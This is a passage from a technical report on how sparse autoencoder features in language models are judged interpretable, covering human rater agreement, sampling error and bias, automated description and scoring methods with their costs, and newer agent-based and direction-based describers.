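In the intruder study, Paulo and Belrose both worked through a set of 40 features. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three people recruited at a university to read texts that activate a feature, describe the feature in a sentence, and predict which of 15 new texts would activate it. Each did this for 30 features, making 450 predictions. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two interpretability researchers to rate automatically written accounts of 40 features on a five-point scale. Each account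 linked what activates the feature to its effect on the output. The raters saw neither the automated scores nor each other's ratings.

| Study | Features | People | Correlation between people | Correlation with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* | 40 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.86 and 0.69 |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 | 3 | – | 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 |
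| Liu and colleagues | 40 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.81 and 0.78 |

Across all 56 features, the correlation between human and language-model accuracy at finding intruders was 0.85, and the human was usually more accurate. Paulo and Belrose take this as good news, because it suggests that the language model isn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

The three people in Jin and colleagues' study made the same prediction as the language model 97.3% of the time, yet the correlation between their scores for features fell as low as 0.63. Both figures can be right because most features have similar scores, so a few small changes are enough to reorder them. A mismatch of 2.7% is about 12 predictions out of 450, and each one can change a feature's score by a fifteenth. The average score in these dictionaries is about 0.92, with most features near the top.

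Raw agreement also includes agreement by luck. Liu and colleagues' two raters agreed on 92.5% of the features about whether the account was good enough to pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater had given the same number of passes, but at random. The reported kappa of 0.83 implies that chance would have produced about 57% agreement. The raters agreed less on how a feature's input and output are related (whether they share a concept, are linked by a shift in meaning, or have no clear connection). They agreed on 70% of these labels, with a kappa of 0.58.

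Liu and colleagues chose these 40 features to include low, middling and high automated scores, rather than drawing a simple random sample. That is a sensible way to test a scorer, but it tends to raise correlations, because people rarely confuse very good accounts with very bad ones. It also makes the average rating a poor guide to the dictionary as a whole.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* checks its annotators against cases with known answers. The annotators compared 102 texts with examples that activate a feature, without knowing where each text came from. Of these texts, 24 activated the feature, 16 were written for some other feature, and 62 were written to resemble the examples but failed to activate the feature. The annotators rated all 16 unrelated texts as unrelated or weakly related, so they were paying attention. They called 83% of the 24 activating texts and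 79% of the 62 failed texts indistinguishable from the examples. The study attributes the failures to the features rather than the texts. That is plausible, but with so few texts the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points.

Paid online raters make more mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of 13% even on plain concepts such as "lizard". At that rate, most positive ratings for a rare concept are wrong. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a lizard, a rater will mark about 9 of them and about 129 of the others, so 94% of the marked images have no lizard. The remedy is to treat each rating as evidence and combine several with Bayes' rule. If an image has a 1% chance of containing a lizard, one "yes" raises that to 6%, two to 31% and three to 75%. The same arithmetic applies to features, since most concepts are absent from most texts.

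### How many features are enough

Suppose an annotator draws 100 features at random and finds 70 of them interpretable. The 95% margin of error is

$$m = 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\;\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

where $p$ is the share found interpretable, $n$ is the number of features drawn and $N$ is the number in the dictionary. With $p = 0.7$ and $n = 100$, the part before the last root comes to 0.09, or 9 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 61% and 79%. The last root is the only place where the size of the dictionary matters. It is 0.99995 for a dictionary of one million features and even closer to 1 for 34 million, so the margin is 9 points for both.

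Scoring a random sample takes far less time than a full check, which would take decades of reading. A margin of error of 1 point requires about 8,100 features, whatever the size of the dictionary. At a minute each, scoring them takes 135 hours.

Comparing two averages requires larger samples than estimating one, because both averages have a margin of error. If 70 of 100 features are interpretable in one dictionary and 60 of 100 in another, the 10-point difference has a margin of 13 points and could easily be luck. With samples of 50, like the one from Claude 3 Sonnet, only large differences can be distinguished from chance. If 80% of the features and 20% of the neurons had seemed clear, the 60-point difference would have had a margin of 16 points.

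The formula assumes independent draws, but Jermyn's 412 intervals came from only 162 features and neurons, and two intervals of the same feature usually have something in common. In the worst case, the 412 intervals carry only as much information as 162 independent scores. The formula also accounts only for sampling error, not for the annotator's mistakes. If an annotator recognizes every good feature but also passes one bad feature in five, they will report that 70% are good when the truth is 62.5%. Scoring 8,100 features would reduce the sampling error but would not correct this bias.

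Rare kinds of feature are much harder to deal with. Suppose that features for some dangerous behaviour make up 1 in 100,000. In the largest Claude dictionary, that would be more than 300 features. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{1000} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1%. For a 95% chance of seeing even one, the annotator would have to read about 300,000 features, which would take two and a half working years at a minute each. Finding none is weak evidence too. After 1,000 features without a single example, one can say with 95% confidence only that the kind makes up less than about 0.3% of the dictionary. Among the roughly 12 million live features, that still allows for 35,000.

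### Which features to draw

All of this assumes that every feature has the same chance of being drawn, but researchers usually leave some out first. If they didn't, about 65 of every 100 features drawn from the largest Claude dictionary would be dead, leaving 35 to judge and widening the margin of error from 9 points to 15. Bricken and colleagues excluded the dead features and the 292 that are almost never active, together 11% of the dictionary. They report that almost none of the very rare features make sense. If 80% of the remaining features were interpretable and none of the excluded ones were, the share for the whole dictionary would be 71%.

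Other filters remove far more. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* starts from 10,000 random features in a dictionary of one million and keeps 2,061. The rest were active on fewer than 15 texts in a sample of 2 million tokens, or often became inactive when the texts were cut to short snippets. According to the paper, this filtering may favour simpler features. Its averages therefore describe about a fifth of the dictionary.

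Even among live features, giving each an equal chance of being sampled is only one reasonable rule. For example, a dictionary might have 900 clear features and 100 muddled ones. If each clear feature is active on 100 of a million tokens and each muddled one on 900, each group has 90,000 activations in total. An active clear feature might also change the output four times as much as an active muddled one.

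| How features are drawn | Clear features in the sample | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each with the same chance | 90% | How much of the dictionary makes sense? |
| By how often they are active | 50% | How much of the activity on a typical text makes sense? |
| By their total effect on the output | 80% | How much of the features' influence makes sense? |

All three percentages are correct for the same dictionary. The choice of sampling rule can matter a lot, because some features in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary are active a thousand times as often as others. It can also reverse a comparison, as it did between Quirke and colleagues' all-or-nothing features and ordinary ones. Researchers can also switch rules without noticing. If they pick random tokens and then read a feature active on each, they are sampling features roughly by frequency and will seldom see the rare ones.

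Researchers can use a sample drawn by one rule to answer another question if they weight each feature to correct for its chance of being drawn. In the example, 100 features drawn by frequency would include about 50 clear and 50 muddled ones. If each feature's weight is 1 divided by its number of activations, the clear ones have a total weight of 50/100, or 0.5, and the muddled ones 50/900, or about 0.056. The clear share is then 0.5 out of 0.556, which is 90% again.

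Oikarinen and colleagues use the same correction to choose images for their raters. A random handful of images would seldom contain the concept at all, so they favour images on which the neuron is strongly active and on which a cheap image model detects the concept. They then estimate the correlation as

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen images, $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ is the raters' answer, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of drawing image $i$ is $p_i$ under uniform sampling and $q_i$ under the sampling actually used. Sampling this way needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same accuracy. Together with the Bayesian treatment of ratings, it reduced the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720. Researchers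 could similarly look for rare kinds of feature by oversampling the part of the dictionary where they expect them, but this only helps if they have a rough idea of where to look.

### Good averages, uncertain features

The average score across many features can be precise even when the scores for single features are very imprecise. In the intruder study, each person saw each feature in the set of 40 only three to five times. With four attempts, a person's accuracy on a feature can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and any of these results is possible if their true accuracy is 65%. These errors mostly cancel out when averaged over dozens of features.

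van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, show the same problem with automated scores, on about 250 features per experiment. In one small model, the average score on a test of whether texts match a description stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But when they changed only which example texts were drawn from a single collection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. This happened with three of the four kinds of score they tried.

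A random sample with careful raters can therefore support a statement such as "about 70% of the live features in this dictionary make sense", or show that one dictionary is clearly better than another. But it only shows that a particular feature from that dictionary has about a 70% chance of making sense. An engineer who wants to build an alarm on one feature has to test that feature on many more texts than any of these annotators read for it.

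## Language models that describe features from their activations

Human raters can show what share of a dictionary's features make sense, but they leave almost all of the features unlabeled. A researcher who finds 200 features active on a token needs a description of each one, and nobody has written those by hand for a dictionary of millions. Language models now write the descriptions and usually test them too.

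### Describe, predict, compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, worked out the basic procedure at OpenAI. They used it on the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model, with GPT-4 as both the describer and the scorer. The same steps work for anything that has an activation on every token:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model under study and record the neuron's activation on every token.
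2. Show the describer a few excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation next to each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the scorer this description and some new excerpts without activations, and ask it to predict the activation on every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

The result is the *simulation score*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(p_t - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}}$$

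Here $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $p_t$ is the prediction, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they don't track the activations.

For example, suppose that a feature has the activations below on an eight-word sentence, and that two describers have written different descriptions of it.

| | She | tuned | the | old | cello | before | the | concert |
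|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "musical instruments" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "anything to do with music" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

For "musical instruments", the numerator is 72.5 and the two sums of squares are 69.5 and 87.5, so the score is 72.5/√(69.5 × 87.5), or 0.93. The broader description scores 0.84. The narrow one scores higher even though it misses two of the three active words, because the correlation depends mostly on the strongest activation.

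According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, which has the same title, GPT-4 wrote descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of the model. Most of them scored badly. Only about 1,000 neurons, or one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, according to Feldhus and Kopf's survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). Even high-scoring descriptions were often wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the best-scoring descriptions as predictions of when a neuron would be active and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, meaning that about a third of the predicted activations didn't happen and the descriptions missed half of the real ones.

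A low score is hard to interpret because the neuron may have no single meaning, the description may be poor, or the scorer may have applied a good description badly. OpenAI found that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people, and that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Poor descriptions therefore caused at least some of the low scores. Feldhus and Kopf worry that high scores may reflect the scorer's own skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the description.

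The procedure also explains neurons only in terms of the input. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter or might be used to count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would get a high simulation score in either case.

### Anthropic's version for sparse features

Bills and colleagues tested descriptions on a mixture of the strongest excerpts and random ones. For sparse features, this mixture is too easy a test. Suppose half the test excerpts are legal documents where a feature has an activation of 10 on every second token, and the other half are random texts where it is inactive. A scorer that predicts 10 on every token of the legal documents and 0 everywhere else gets a correlation of 0.58, even though its predictions don't distinguish the tokens in a legal document that activate the feature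 from those that don't.

Bricken and colleagues had Claude 2 describe each feature from 49 examples that covered the whole range of activation: ten from the top activation interval, two from each of 12 other intervals, five random ones, and ten in which the feature's top tokens appeared in other contexts. The last group matters for a feature that responds to "the" only in texts about machine learning, because the prompt must also include "the" where the feature is inactive. The prompt also listed the next tokens that the feature makes more and less likely.

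In a new conversation, Claude was then given the description and 60 new examples of nine tokens each, and predicted an activation from 0 to 9 for all 540 tokens. Six examples came from the top interval, 24 came from the other intervals, ten were random, and 20 showed the top tokens out of context. Bricken and colleagues put all 60 examples in one prompt to save compute, though they would have preferred a separate prompt for each. If Claude predicted the same number for every token, usually 0, they could not calculate a correlation and gave the feature a score of zero.

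Bricken and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the activations rather than their size. In the example above, this reverses the result. "Anything to do with music" scores 0.97 and "musical instruments" only 0.66, because the narrow description ranks "tuned" and "concert" equal to "the". In practice, however, they found nearly identical distributions of scores with both kinds of correlation, and features scored clearly higher than neurons on both.

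A test set full of activating examples is nothing like ordinary text, where a feature is almost always inactive. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by reweighting. Each token from a random example got a weight of 1, and each token from an activation interval got a weight equal to

$$\text{share of all tokens on which the feature is active} \times \text{share of its activations in that interval}$$

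If a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and an interval holds a tenth of its activations, the weight is 0.00001. Even if all 450 selected tokens had that weight, they would add up to 0.0045, compared with 90 for the 90 random tokens. The score then depends almost entirely on text where the feature is inactive. A description can score well by leading the scorer to predict zero nearly everywhere, and a few false alarms can ruin its score. Many features had reweighted scores close to zero, while the scores of neurons, which are active much more often, changed less. The reweighting is statistically correct, but it measures something few people want to know about a rare feature.

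Templeton and colleagues ran an automated comparison of 100 random features and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, and the features again did better. A sample of 100 is enough to compare averages, but it leaves millions of other features without a description or a score.

### Why simulation became too expensive

The most ambitious use of simulation, replacing a whole layer of activations with predictions from descriptions, shows the cost problem most clearly. The 2023 estimate of $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on one text assumes that the scorer goes through the text once per feature, at 12.5 to 25 cents each time. At that rate, simulating the 33,554,432 features of the largest Claude dictionary on the same text would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million, and a serious test would need many texts.

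Scoring a description takes less text, but the scorer still has to produce a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, counted the tokens needed to score one feature on 100 short texts. If the scorer writes out its predictions one at a time, it reads 497,000 tokens and writes 47,000. A faster method gets all the predictions at once and needs 105,000 tokens, but it requires the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its own prompt, and the companies behind the leading closed models don't reveal those.

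Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this work is unnecessary. Sparse features are inactive nearly all the time, so the main thing to predict is whether a feature is active at all. For example, if a feature is active on one token in 1,000, with strengths spread evenly between 2 and 8, knowing only whether it is active accounts for 89% of the variance in its activation. They therefore treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier and ask the scorer to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

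### Four cheaper scores

In *detection*, the scorer gets the description and five texts in random order, and labels each text 1 if it fits the description or 0 if it doesn't. It doesn't have to say which token activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, the texts come with some tokens already marked, and the scorer decides whether the right tokens are marked. For a feature described as "positions in American football", marking "tight end" would be correct and marking "about" would be incorrect. For both methods, random guessing gives an accuracy of 50% when half of the items are correct.

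*Surprisal* scoring asks the scorer no question at all. It measures how much the description helps a language model predict the text:

$$v(s) = \log P(s \mid z) - \log P(s \mid z_0)$$

Here $s$ is the text, $z$ is the description, and $z_0$ is a stand-in description, "Various unrelated sentences". A good description makes $v$ larger for activating texts than for others. The score is the probability that a random activating text has a higher $v$ than a random non-activating one. If three activating texts have values of 6, 4 and 0.5, and three non-activating texts have values of 1, −1 and −2, the activating text has the higher $v$ in eight of the nine pairs, so the score is 0.89.

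*Embedding* scoring treats the description as a search query. A 400-million-parameter model turns the description and each text into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the lists replaces $v$. A 7-billion-parameter model did not do much better.

Paulo and colleagues calculated all these scores for 800 descriptions of features in Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. They also asked people to rate how well descriptions fitted the texts, for 81 features and 700 texts in total.

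| Score | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with people's ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | – | 0.60 | $3,600 or $18,700 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | $50 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | – |

The costs of the first three are for scoring 100 texts per feature with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, detection would cost $5,500 and simulation up to $219,100. The two simulation prices are for the all-at-once and token-by-token methods.

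With only 81 features, the differences between fuzzing, simulation and detection in the third column could be due to chance, but embedding and surprisal score too far below them for chance to explain the gap. The table gives no reason to pay for simulation, since fuzzing agrees with people about as well and costs at most a fifth as much. Paulo and colleagues recommend using fuzzing and detection together, and using embedding only for quick rounds of improvement or for separating clearly bad descriptions from good ones.

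Smaller studies have continued to use simulation. In their November 2025 survey, Feldhus and Kopf list eleven studies that used it and one, by Paulo and colleagues, that used detection and fuzzing.

An earlier version of the method had looked shakier. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works, reported that the average of detection and fuzzing had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation. But on descriptions written from random activating examples, detection and fuzzing had no correlation with each other, and the scorer failed completely to recognize texts with the wrong tokens marked. The group suspected that the task was too hard for the model. By the time of the later study, the two scores had a correlation of 0.73. (Test items can also be too easy, which matters for the control experiments discussed later.)

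### When the scores disagree

A feature can score high on one method and low on another. Paulo and colleagues examined a feature whose description is about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scores 0.9 on fuzzing, because the marked tokens are verbs such as "is", but only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Almost every English text contains such a verb, so the scorer can't use the description to choose between texts.

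Another feature responds to web addresses that contain search parameters. Its description scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In the fuzzing test, the marked text is either a web address or something else, so the choice is obvious. In simulation, the scorer has to identify which parts of the address activate the feature, and the description doesn't specify them. The high fuzzing score means the description can be trusted for a rough idea of what the feature is about, but the low simulation score means it is a poor guide to exactly when the feature is active.

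Embedding scoring fails for features that are active on words whose meaning has little to do with the subject of the text. For example, a feature for logical connectives is active on "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. Its simulation score is 0.73 because the scorer easily finds the word, but its embedding score is 0.43 because the sentence doesn't resemble a description of connectives. Simulation can also score lower than embedding. A feature described in terms of direction and movement has an embedding score of 0.74, because most of its texts mention motion, but a simulation score of 0.04, because the scorer picks the wrong words in them.

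None of these four scores works well for a feature that is best described by its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs, and its detection score was 0.6. They designed a separate measure, intervention scoring, for such features.

### What the describer gets to see

The examples shown to the describer can matter as much as the choice of score. Paulo and colleagues normally gave the describer 40 texts of 32 tokens each, and they compared texts from the top of the activation range with texts from the whole range. They tested each description on 100 activating texts, ten from each activation decile, and 100 non-activating texts.

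For one feature, the strongest examples led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range led to a longer description that also included the words "buff" and "buffs" and the name Buffy. This feature seems to respond to a string of letters as much as to an idea. The broader description scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one.

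For another feature, the describer did better with the strongest examples. From those it wrote a description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. From examples across the whole range, it wrote one about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. Anyone who had seen only the second description would have wrongly concluded that the feature was uninterpretable.

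Descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activations scored higher on average than those based on only the strongest examples. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out non-activating texts, but their accuracy fell faster as activations got weaker. Paulo and colleagues call this lower sensitivity because they treat the description as the classifier. In this report's terms, it is lower specificity, since the described concept is often absent when the feature is active. A researcher who both writes and tests descriptions on the strongest examples, which Paulo and colleagues point out was common practice, would never notice this drop in accuracy.

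Other choices mattered less. Asking the describer to reason step by step didn't help much, and showing it more examples raised scores only slightly. Whether the texts came from the autoencoder's training data made little difference to the features that were active, but it affected how many were active. This matters because a feature that is inactive on the sample gets no description, even if it would be easy to describe. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% were inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens from one collection, but only 1% were inactive on a sample from another collection that was closer to the training data.

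With the usual settings, the median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions. These scores are easy to overestimate because half of the test texts activate the feature. A scorer that accepts 75% of activating texts and 25% of the others has an accuracy of 75% on such a test. In ordinary text, a feature might be active in one text out of 1,000. Out of 1,000 ordinary texts, the scorer would accept about 250, of which fewer than one on average would activate the feature. The real error rate on random text may be lower for features with unusual subjects, but an accuracy of 75% is not enough to search for a feature's texts by its description.

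### Tests that need no description

A bad description can make a good feature look bad, so some researchers leave the description out. The scorer instead sees examples that activate the feature and judges new text directly from them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly describe two such tests, which they present as preliminary work.

A feature that appears to stand for flowers may be active on a description of one kind of flower but not on another. The *contrastive* test is meant to measure how often this common problem occurs. It covers about a hundred concepts, including photosynthesis, sarcasm, sham elections and unbalanced brackets in code. For each concept, Claude wrote two sentences that were as similar as possible, except that only one involved the concept. For each feature that is active on just one sentence in a pair, the scorer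 sees examples that activate the feature, then both sentences, and has to choose the one that activates it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Researchers can count every answer equally or weight each one by how strongly the feature was active, relative to its maximum. If the scorer is right about one sentence where the activation is 60% of the maximum and wrong about two where it is 10%, the unweighted accuracy is 33% and the weighted accuracy is 75%. AIZI and his critics disagree over the same choice for the weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

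In the *sort* test, the scorer is given the strongest examples of two features and one further text, and picks which feature the text activates. This is often easy when the two features are chosen at random, since one might respond to Korean and the other to array indexes. It is much harder when they are closely related, and the test then shows whether a reader can see any difference between them.

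Anthropic used these tests to compare six designs of sparse autoencoder on a medium-sized model. The standard design had about 260,000 features, and Claude 3 Haiku did the scoring. The newer designs all did better than the original, but the differences among them were too small to interpret.

The team had many candidate measures and kept the three that improved most reliably when the autoencoder's loss improved, because earlier experience had convinced them that a lower loss means better features. This is a sensible way to remove noisy measures, but measures selected for agreeing with the loss can't provide independent evidence that a lower loss makes features easier to understand.

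Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, in which one of five texts doesn't belong, also works without descriptions. Unlike the sort test, it uses texts from every level of activation and tests only one feature at a time, so it measures whether that feature's texts have something recognizable in common.

These tests make it easier to find the cause of a low detection score. If the scorer can pick out the intruder but can't use the description, the description is at fault. If it fails at both, the feature is probably muddled. The tests can't replace descriptions, because a researcher who sees a 90% score on the intruder test still doesn't know what the feature is about.

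### What it would cost to describe everything

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) searches Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, for features specific to one language. GPT-4.1 described each feature from its 40 strongest examples, then scored the description by detection and fuzzing, with 100 examples for each. The paper reports a total cost of about $50 for 540 features, with $5 spent on descriptions and $45 on scoring.

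That is a little over 9 cents per feature. At this price, the 33,554,432 features of the largest Claude dictionary would cost $3.1 million, including $2.8 million for scoring. The table compares this with the prices from Paulo and colleagues, for all the features and for the 35% that are live.

| Method | Per feature | All features | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only, GPT-4.1 (Andrylie and colleagues) | 0.9 cents | $311,000 | $109,000 |
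| Detection and fuzzing, GPT-4.1 (Andrylie and colleagues) | 8.3 cents | $2.8 million | $979,000 |
| Detection and fuzzing, Llama 3.1 70B (Paulo and colleagues) | 1.3 cents | $424,000 | $148,000 |
| Simulation, token by token, Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 cents | $6.3 million | $2.2 million |
| Embedding | 0.05 cents | $17,000 | $6,000 |

A large AI company can afford a million dollars to describe and score every live feature in the Claude dictionary, but a university group usually can't, and that dictionary covers only one layer. Andrylie and colleagues searched 16 dictionaries containing about 2 million features. Describing and scoring them all would have cost around $194,000 at the same rate. To spend less, they first counted how often each feature was active in each of 15 languages, which needs no describer, and then paid for descriptions of only the 540 that stood out.

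Sampling saves even more when the aim is to estimate an average. A margin of error of one percentage point requires a sample of 8,100 features, which would cost about $750. Spending millions of dollars to cover every feature makes sense only for someone who needs to look up individual features.

Published prices can understate the cost of describing and scoring features. EleutherAI announced in 2024 that it could describe and score 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The price list in the same post is based on five test texts per feature, but the group's experiments used 70 for each kind of score. With 70 texts, a single round of scoring with Claude would cost about $53,000 instead of $3,800. Paulo and colleagues estimated that describing a million features would cost $200, but at the price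 per token implied by their scoring table, the example texts alone would cost more than $400.

The results from Andrylie and colleagues also fit what Paulo and colleagues found about strong examples. Median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. When the scorer marked an item as activating the feature, it was right 85% of the time, but it identified only 64% of the items that did. One would expect this pattern from descriptions based on the 40 strongest examples and tested on the whole range, although the languages themselves may also have contributed.

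### Practice in 2026

Newer studies use cheaper models and fewer examples. Marcílio-Jr and Eler's browsing tool bases each description on 16 texts, and Jin and colleagues tested theirs on 15. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, to write each description in at most 20 words from ten documents and then test it on 50 others.

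Their test combines fuzzing with simulation. They sort documents into bins by how strongly each activates the feature, with a separate bin for documents that don't activate it. They give the scorer a short snippet of each document with the active words marked, and it guesses the document's bin. The score is the Spearman correlation between the guessed and true bins. The test accounts for activation strength, which detection ignores, and takes only one guess per document, whereas simulation needs one per token.

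The new test is also cheap because its fifty snippets, at about 40 tokens each, total 2,000 tokens and fit in one prompt, so the instructions appear only once. Detection in the 2025 study used 17,000 tokens per feature, about 70% of them repeated instructions and worked examples. If the new test uses a total of 3,000 tokens per feature, scoring all 34 million features of the largest Claude dictionary would cost about $35,000 at the Llama price from that study.

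Dugan and colleagues let their detector for AI-written text use only features with a minimum score of 0.7 or 0.85. The number of features that pass depends on the documents. Using the same public dictionaries, with 65,536 features over four layers, they found that 33,624 features scored above 0.7 on a broad mixture of human and AI writing, but only 22,332 did on peer reviews of scientific papers.

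A strict cutoff is also hard to apply reliably when each score is a correlation based on 50 documents, because the margin of error is roughly 0.14 at a true value of 0.7. In one of their experiments, 44 of the 124 features above the cutoff scored between 0.700 and 0.707, so chance probably determined whether many of them passed.

Still, the scores are informative. For those 124 features, Gemini rewrote documents to remove whatever a feature's description mentioned. Dugan and colleagues compared the effect of this rewriting on the detector with the effect of setting the feature itself to zero. The two effects should be similar if the description is accurate. Their correlation was 0.78 for the features with the lowest scores and 0.87 for those with the highest.

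## How the quality of the describer changed the verdict on neurons

A description can score low because the neuron has no single clear meaning or because the description is poor. In 2023, most researchers attributed low scores to the neurons. Anthropic wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and this view was a main reason for training sparse autoencoders. Describers have since improved, and in late 2026 two research groups reported that neurons in current language models are mostly easy to describe.

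A little arithmetic shows why the old scores couldn't settle the matter. Suppose that a share $s$ of a model's neurons have a good short description, and that the describer finds it with probability $d$. If bad descriptions never pass the test, the share of neurons that pass is

$$o = s \times d$$

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that the OpenAI project he started in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That result is equally consistent with two explanations: either 1.7% of neurons make sense and the describer is perfect, or 90% make sense and the describer succeeds on one in 53 of them.

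### Describers that test their guesses

An agent, meaning a language model that runs experiments and acts on the results, can discover that its description of a feature is wrong, unlike a describer that sees the feature's texts once and writes one sentence. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents one called InterpAgent. For each candidate description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then runs them through the model being studied. It scores the description on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and surprisal, and revises it to improve on the measures where it did worst.

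One feature in Google's Gemma 2 was first described as expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. Every revision made after testing mentioned informal French. The texts did involve technical trouble, but the first description left out that they were in French.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the first description with up to four revisions by the same language model, and counted how often each came out on top:

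| Describer | Features | First description best | A revision best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They take this as a consistent improvement, but the first description is being compared with as many as four revisions. If all five were equally good, one of the revisions would win 80% of the time by chance, or 67% if there were only two revisions. By that standard, the revisions by Gemini and Claude were on average about as good as the first attempt, and those by GPT-4o mini were probably worse. Picking the best of five is still better than keeping the first, but a describer that wrote five descriptions at once might do just as well. The French feature is better evidence that testing helps than the win rates.

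If two descriptions with different meanings score about equally well, the agent flags the feature as polysemantic and reports both. For one feature, the leading candidates concerned code and equations, medical research, and a mixture of pharmacology and geometry. A feature that responds to several unrelated concepts would produce such a tie, but so would a feature that responds to a single concept the agent never proposed, which makes the flag as ambiguous as a low score.

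### A describer that reads the direction

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, do without example texts when they describe a feature. They train a language model to describe the feature from its direction alone. The model gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and at a chosen layer they add the direction to the activations of some of the prompt's tokens:

$$\mathbf{h}'_s = \mathbf{h}_s + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

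Here $\mathbf{h}_s$ is the list of activations for token $s$, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, $\bar n$ is the average length of the lists before the change, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The later layers process the altered lists, and the model writes its answer. Training adjusts only the part of the model after the chosen layer, using 12,000 to 48,000 features with existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website. A language model filters out unreliable descriptions before training.

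The measure of success is how often a new description agrees with the one on Neuronpedia, for features the describer never saw in training. With 12,000 training examples and a layer about a quarter of the way through the model, agreement was 20% for a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, 33% for one with 4 billion and 48% for one with 27 billion. With 48,000 examples, the largest model reached 52%, and 80% on a small set of features the dictionary's training had favoured.

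Each model described features from its own dictionary, so the rise with size could come from better describers, clearer features, or both. Agreement also falls in later layers, to about 25% at layer 53 of the largest model. A feature's direction enters at the layer it came from, and only the layers after that can process it, so the describer has much less of the model to work with when the feature is late. The drop therefore doesn't show that late features make less sense.

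The method is quick because it doesn't require searching a large collection of text for each new dictionary. But the Neuronpedia descriptions came from each feature's strongest examples, and a model that learns to imitate them will probably repeat their omissions. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove a description correct.

### The case for neurons

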